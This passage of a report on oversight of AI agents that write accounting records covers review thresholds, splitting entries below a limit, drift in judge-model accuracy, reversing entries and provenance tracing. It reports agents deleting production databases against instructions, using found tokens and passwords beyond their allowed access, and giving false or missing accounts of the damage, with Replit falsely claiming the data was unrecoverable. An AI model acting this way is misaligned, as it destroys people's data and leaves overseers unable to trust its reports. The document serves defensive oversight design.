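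Many auditors use monetary-unit sampling, in which every dollar has the same chance of selection, so an $80,000 entry has 200 times as many chances to be selected as a $400 entry. This is an efficient way to find large overstatements, but a poor way to count errors. Suppose a $1 million account contains 10 entries of $80,000 and 500 entries of $400, and 25 of the small ones are wrong. If the auditor selects every 10,000th dollar, the sample will include all the large entries but only about 20 small ones, and there is roughly a 36% chance that it will miss all 25 errors. A simple random sample of 100 entries would miss them all less than 1% of the time.

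The errors in those 25 entries could total only a few hundred dollars, so an auditor may be right to ignore them. The company has more reason to care, because an agent that gets 5% of small invoices wrong may make the same mistake on a large one.

Value-weighted sampling is also poor at catching understatements. If an agent enters a $4,800 debt as $480, the entry becomes a tenth as likely to be selected. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, recommends the method for data with few errors, more overstatements than understatements and no zero-dollar items. A change to a supplier's bank account has no dollar value, so the method would never select it. A better plan for agent-generated records is to check every large entry and every change of bank details, then randomly sample the rest.

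### When a record is worth reviewing

Once a company has estimates of recall and error rates, it can decide which records to merge automatically. Review is worth its cost if:

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Here *r* is the recall of the review, *p* is the probability that the record is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong record merges and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose *r* is 75%, *p* is 0.5% and *c* is $3. The break-even loss is then $800. If an error would cost the full amount of the record, reviewing a $400 record prevents an average loss of $1.50, which is less than the review costs, so the record should merge automatically. Reviewing a $4,800 record prevents an average loss of $18, so someone should review it.

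An error rarely costs the full amount, though. On invoice 7731 the overpayment would be $800, so review would only just break even. The company should compare the cost of review with the likely loss, including the cost of tracing and undoing whatever other agents did because of the error.

The probability also has to describe the records that reach this review. In the worked example, 3% of the original proposals are wrong, but only 0.86% of those that reach the model reviewer are (84 of 9,784). Using 3% would make the review look more than three times as valuable as it is.

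*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent deciding whether to act or ask a person, assuming the person's answer is final. The agent should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − *c* ÷ *L*. With a $3 review, the threshold is 99.25% for a $400 loss and 99.94% for a $4,800 loss. The paper also proves that a consistent bias in the agent's probability estimates raises the expected cost. The probability should therefore come from measured error rates for similar records, not from the agent's confidence.

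The cost and recall of a review both change with workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that time spent on one output delays everything behind it in the queue. If a busy month-end raises the cost of a review from $3 to $6, the break-even loss doubles to $1,600. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also models reviewers as becoming less reliable as cases pile up. At 25% recall and $3 per review, the break-even loss would be $2,400.

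The rule suits ordinary mistakes better than fraud, because a forger can choose an amount just below the limit. It also shouldn't be used to decide whether to check critical fields such as bank account numbers. Lonkar proves that a weighted average can look good even when one critical field is always wrong, and recommends a separate maximum error rate for each of these fields.

### The price of false rejections

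Holding a correct record has a cost too. The company may pay late, lose a discount or annoy a supplier, and someone has to release the record. Theodoro and Theodoro's charge of R$250 per false finding put a price on part of this. Adding it to the rule gives:

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *d*

Here *f* is the share of correct records that the review blocks, and *d* is the cost of blocking one. If *f* is 2% and *d* is $50, false rejections add about $1 to the $3 cost of each review, which raises the break-even loss from $800 to about $1,065.

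False rejections barely affect the residual error rate, so a company that tracks only that rate may overlook them. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) uses the error rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to calculate the share of work that a screening step sends for further review. In the worked example, a combined false-rejection rate of 2% would block 194 correct records along with the 258 wrong ones. More than two in five blocked records would be correct, but the residual error rate would rise only from 0.43% to 0.44%.

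### Splitting a change to stay below the limit

If every record above $800 goes to review, an agent can avoid review by splitting a $4,800 entry into 12 entries of $400. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, simply because it has seen large entries wait and small ones merge. Small proposals can also be good practice for other reasons.

The merge software should therefore apply the limit to the combined value of related records. For the monitors, it could add up all records under the same purchase order, and all records for the same supplier within a month, whichever agent wrote them. The monthly total misses records spread over several months, so the purchase order total matters more.

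The company should also review a random sample of the records below the limit. Then a small amount doesn't guarantee that a record escapes review, and the company can estimate how many small records are wrong.

### Why a model update voids old measurements

A new model version may make different mistakes, and the company's checks may catch them less often. The reviewer's measured recall may therefore no longer apply, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

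Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared the verdicts of three model judges with test results for 35 coding agents on the same 250 problems. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, wrongly accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent. All three judges tended to accept more failures from stronger agents, even on the same problems. Some test results were wrong, but a separate model's review of 489 cases found no sign that these errors explained the pattern.

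A reviewer's mistakes also affect any error rate that a company estimates from its verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for them with a set of cases that people have also judged. The standard correction is:

share of records that are correct = (*v* − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*)

Here *v* is the share of all records that the reviewer accepts, *s* is the share of correct records it accepts, and *a* is the share of wrong records it accepts. Suppose *s* is 98%, *a* is 50% and 3% of records are wrong. The reviewer then accepts 96.56% of all records, and the formula correctly gives 97% as the share of all records that are correct.

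Suppose a new agent is wrong just as often but more convincing, so the reviewer accepts 80% of its wrong records. The reviewer's overall acceptance rate rises to 97.46%. With the old value of *a*, the formula would give an error rate of about 1.1%, though the true rate is still 3%.

In Li's coding data, applying a correction from the old version of an agent to the new one made the comparison between them less accurate in 59 of 60 cases, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The company therefore needs to check a fresh random sample of the new agent's work against independent evidence. Rechecking the reviewer on saved old records would not reveal this problem, because those records don't contain the new agent's mistakes.

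Lonkar recommends repeating the qualification tests after any change to the model, its instructions, the document-reading software, the rules or the review limit. New versions can first run in shadow mode, processing real documents without affecting the ledger, so the company can sample their records before any mistakes can do harm.

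## Finding and reversing wrong records after the merge

Suppose the wrong entry for invoice 7731 merges on 3 March, the company pays $4,800 on 17 March, and a sample check on 20 April finds that only 10 monitors arrived. Restoring the ledger from the 2 March backup would remove the error, but it would also remove seven weeks of correct entries, and the supplier would still have the extra $800. Re-entering the later records would not fix everything either, because some of them depend on the wrong figure.

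### Three deleted databases

Restoring a copy works best when data are missing. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) describe three cases in which an agent deleted a live database. The people affected have published their own accounts.

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted about 1,200 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. SaaStr says it had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. After the deletion, the agent claimed that the data could not be recovered, but according to Fortune (2025), SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it himself.

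In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev asked an agent to remove some duplicate cloud resources. According to his *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the agent loaded an old list of resources and destroyed everything on it, including the database of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, and its automatic backups. He noticed when the site went down. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a copy he could not see and used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion.

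In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the company's database and the backups stored with it. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* contacting the hosting company, Railway, within ten minutes. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Its newest customers then had no accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data.

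### How long wrong values go unnoticed

All three cases were deletions, which people notice much sooner than an $800 overstatement. Evidence from business records suggests that wrong values can last for a year or more.

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their employers. The typical case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* adds that a third of the frauds lasted less than six months and 5% more than five years. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Almost a third of the tips came from customers and suppliers, but a supplier that has been overpaid by $800 has little reason to report it.

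Corrections to published accounts reach back about as far as fraud does, even though most of them fix honest mistakes that nobody was hiding. NACD, an association of company directors, summarises a study of 5,793 such corrections between 2013 and 2022. Fraud was involved in 3% of them, and by the end of 2022 the average correction covered slightly more than a year of accounts. Audit Analytics put the average at 534 days in its 2012 report.

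These figures leave out errors that nobody found. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) estimates that a deliberate misstatement of a company's earnings has a 13.91% chance of detection over five years.

A company can shorten the wait by repeating its checks on merged records. It can also use one known error to find others. The read set in the proposal for invoice 7731 lacked the receiving log, so the company can search for every merged payable with the same gap and compare each with the warehouse's count.

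### Reversing entries

Accountants do not normally erase a wrong entry. They post a second entry that cancels it, called a reversing entry, and then post the correct one:

| Date | Entry | Equipment | Owed to supplier | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Wrong entry | +$4,800 | +$4,800 | |
| 17 March | Payment | | −$4,800 | −$4,800 |
| 20 April | Reversing entry | −$4,800 | −$4,800 | |
| 20 April | Correct entry | +$4,000 | +$4,000 | |
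| | **Balance** | **$4,000** | **−$800** | **−$4,800** |

The balance of −$800 means the supplier now owes the company $800. Nobody reverses the payment entry, because the money did leave the bank. The wrong entry also stays visible, so an auditor can see what the ledger showed in March, who changed it and when. Mnemosyne's rule on preserving evidence serves the same purpose.

If the company has already published its accounts for March, it has to decide whether to reissue them. Deloitte's *Restatements and Corrections of Accounting Errors* explains that a company ordinarily leaves the old accounts unchanged if the error was immaterial and correcting it now would not materially affect the current accounts. It then corrects the error in its next filing.

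### Sagas and compensating transactions

A reversing entry corrects one ledger, but an agent's task may have changed several systems. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with a related problem, transactions that run for hours or days. Locking all the data for that long would block everyone else. They proposed splitting the work into a saga, a sequence of short transactions *T*₁ to *T*ₙ that each commit separately. Each transaction has a compensating transaction, *C*, which undoes its effect. The system guarantees one of two outcomes:

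- all the steps finish: *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ
- the saga stops after step *j*, and the system undoes the finished steps in reverse order: *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

A compensating transaction reverses the effect of an earlier change without necessarily restoring the earlier data. In the paper's example, a saga reserves an airline seat and later has to cancel it. The compensation subtracts one from the current number of reservations, because writing back the old number would erase bookings that other customers made in the meantime. Likewise, if a running total of equipment spending includes the wrong entry, the correction should subtract $800 from today's total and leave later purchases in place.

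Some outside actions have compensations too. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest stopping payment on a cheque and sending a second letter to explain a mistaken first one, but they note that nobody can undo firing a missile. The payment on invoice 7731 falls in between, because the company can ask for its $800 back but cannot make the supplier return it.

Sagas were designed to handle work that stops partway, but the overpayment came from work that had finished. Once a saga ends normally, the system needs no further action, and the last step may not have a compensating transaction. A company that wants to undo agents' work weeks later therefore has to write a compensating transaction for every step, including the payment, and keep the details required to run each one.

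Compensation can also fail, for instance because its code has a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend using a second version of the code or having a person repair the first. The saga holds no locks, so other work can continue during the repair, but other agents can also read a wrong record until it is reversed.

### Tables with two times

To find out who relied on the wrong amount, the company has to know when the ledger showed it. An ordinary table keeps only the current value. A two-time table, which database engineers call bitemporal, stores when a fact held and also when the database recorded it:

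| Amount owed on invoice 7731 | Applies from | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800 | 3 March | 3 March | 20 April |
| $4,000 | 3 March | 20 April | Still current |

The table gives two amounts for the bill on 31 March. The ledger showed $4,800 at the time, which explains why a report from that day used this figure. As far as the company now knows, the right amount was $4,000.

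The two times also distinguish a correction from a real change. If the supplier delivers the missing monitors on 4 May instead of refunding the money, the bill rises to $4,800 from that date. The company adds a row that applies from 4 May, and $4,000 remains the correct amount for March.

Every query has to specify both times, which makes mistakes easier to make. The table also shows when somebody could have read the wrong amount, but not who read it.

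### Tracing what came from the wrong record

Provenance fills that gap if the software stored a read set for each proposal. The search works outward from the error:

1. Start with the wrong version of the record.
2. Find every proposal, report and message whose read set includes that version.
3. Add whatever those produced to the list, and search for anything that read it.
4. Stop when a search finds nothing new.

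Suppose the company has a $6,000 equipment budget for the year and has bought only the monitors. On 20 March one agent writes a budget report that shows $4,800 spent and $1,200 left. The next day another agent uses the report to restock keyboards at $40 each. It needs 50 but orders 30, the most that $1,200 will buy. The company also sends its March accounts to a bank that lends it money. The search finds all of these:

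| Item | Treatment | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry for $4,800 | Reverse | Post the reversing entry and the correct one |
| Payment of $4,800 | Compensate | Ask the supplier for $800 or the two missing monitors |
| Asset register listing 12 monitors | Reverse | Correct the number to 10 and keep the old version |
| Yearly cost of the equipment | Recompute | Spread $4,000 over its life instead of $4,800 |
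| Budget report | Recompute | Show $2,000 left and mark the old report as replaced |
| Order for 30 keyboards | Keep | Order 20 more if the company still needs them |
| March accounts sent to the bank | Disclose | Explain that equipment was $800 too high and that the supplier owed $800 |

The keyboard order relied on a false figure, but cancelling it would make things worse. Tracing therefore produces a list of decisions to check, and software or a person can repeat each one with the correct figure to see whether it changes. If the error had understated the spending, the agent might have ordered too many keyboards, and the company would have to cancel or return some.

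The list can also be too short, because read sets may be incomplete, and they cannot include a figure that a manager read aloud in a meeting. Agents' own notes, such as "only $1,200 left for equipment", need a separate repair like the one Peng and colleagues tested.

### Agents' mistakes on nine database engines

Kaya and colleagues measured how much damage databases can undo. They created data for an invented shop in nine database engines and marked every 50th live record as protected. A trial counted as permanent loss if an agent deleted or wrongly altered protected records and the engine's own recovery features could not restore them.

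The agents ran on six small models that anyone can download, and four of these supply the main results. The tasks contained traps. One told the agent that the test data were full of junk and asked for a clean-up, with the live data close by. Another asked it to free disk space. Agents worked either with the access that each engine's quick-start guide provides, which often allows everything, or with least privilege, meaning only the permissions that ordinary work requires. Each figure below comes from about 432 trials:

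| Engine | Permanent loss, default access | Permanent loss, least privilege | Original records lost, default access | Original records lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
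| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No user accounts | About 6% | No user accounts |

Cassandra did best because it saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table. The last two columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Those trials made up more than half of the losses under default access, and in most of them the agent was following an instruction to remove every table not on a list.

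Least privilege stopped agents from deleting whole tables but usually let them change or delete individual records. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, it therefore protected the backup copy but did little to protect the original records. Some agents that could not delete a table deleted rows from it instead. In 24 of 4,032 restricted trials, an agent used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in the data.

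Another part of the study ran 22 scripted mistakes on four engines, without a model. Without backups, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and engine caused permanent loss, but none did with each vendor's minimum backup. Each backup was made immediately before the mistake, so the test avoided the main difficulty with restoring a ledger, which is keeping the correct records written since the backup. Least privilege prevented every scripted table deletion that used the restricted login, but not those that used a login the script had found with wider permissions. It prevented none of the mass changes to values. An agent that enters invoices must be able to write amounts, so permissions alone cannot stop it from writing a wrong one.

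Of 739 trials in which agents caused damage, at least 20.2% ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. At least 26 of the 616 reports agents wrote missed or denied the change. Kaya and colleagues therefore advise comparing the data before and after to find what needs restoring. The Replit agent's false claim about recovery is another reason not to rely on an agent's report.

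The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They tested no frontier models, and on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey the agents completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks. The trials repeat about a dozen tasks, so small differences between engines mean little. Valkey's losses occurred partly because the layout put live data where every connection starts. The results for Cassandra and ClickHouse depend on a recovery test that the researchers added after seeing the first results. They ran it seconds after each mistake, but ClickHouse normally keeps a deleted table for only 480 seconds.

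### When quick reversal justifies lighter checks

If a company can undo a mistake cheaply, it has less reason to pay for a review before the merge. The saving depends on how often somebody notices in time:

average loss = *q* × *U* + (1 − *q*) × *L*

Here *q* is the share of wrong records that somebody notices while a quick undo still works, *U* is the cost of that undo, and *L* is the loss when the error surfaces later. Suppose *U* is $10 and *L* is $2,000. If people notice 90% of errors in time, the average loss per error is $209. If they notice 5%, it is about $1,900. The $3 review in the earlier example breaks even at a loss of $800, so the company could skip it at 90% but not at 5%.

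A support ticket in the wrong category fits the first case. The team that receives it will usually notice within hours, and moving it back takes almost no effort. The $4,800 entry fits the second, even though a reversing entry takes only a minute to post. After the PocketOS incident, Railway made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours. That is long enough to notice a missing database, but the overpayment on invoice 7731 took seven weeks to find.

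The undo also has to cover the kind of mistake that happened. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply described the two as very different scenarios, because PocketOS had lost a whole storage volume. Companies should also test an undo before relying on it. Grigorev now restores his database every night and runs a simple count, which shows that the copy works but would not detect a wrong amount in the database.

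Delaying outside actions can move a record from the second case towards the first. If invoice 7731 allows 30 days for payment, the company can merge the entry on 3 March, hold the payment until 2 April and compare the entry with the receiving log every night. Budget reports could list such entries separately until they match the log. For a change to a supplier's bank account, a delay helps only if somebody uses it to call the supplier, because money sent to a forger is unlikely to be returned.
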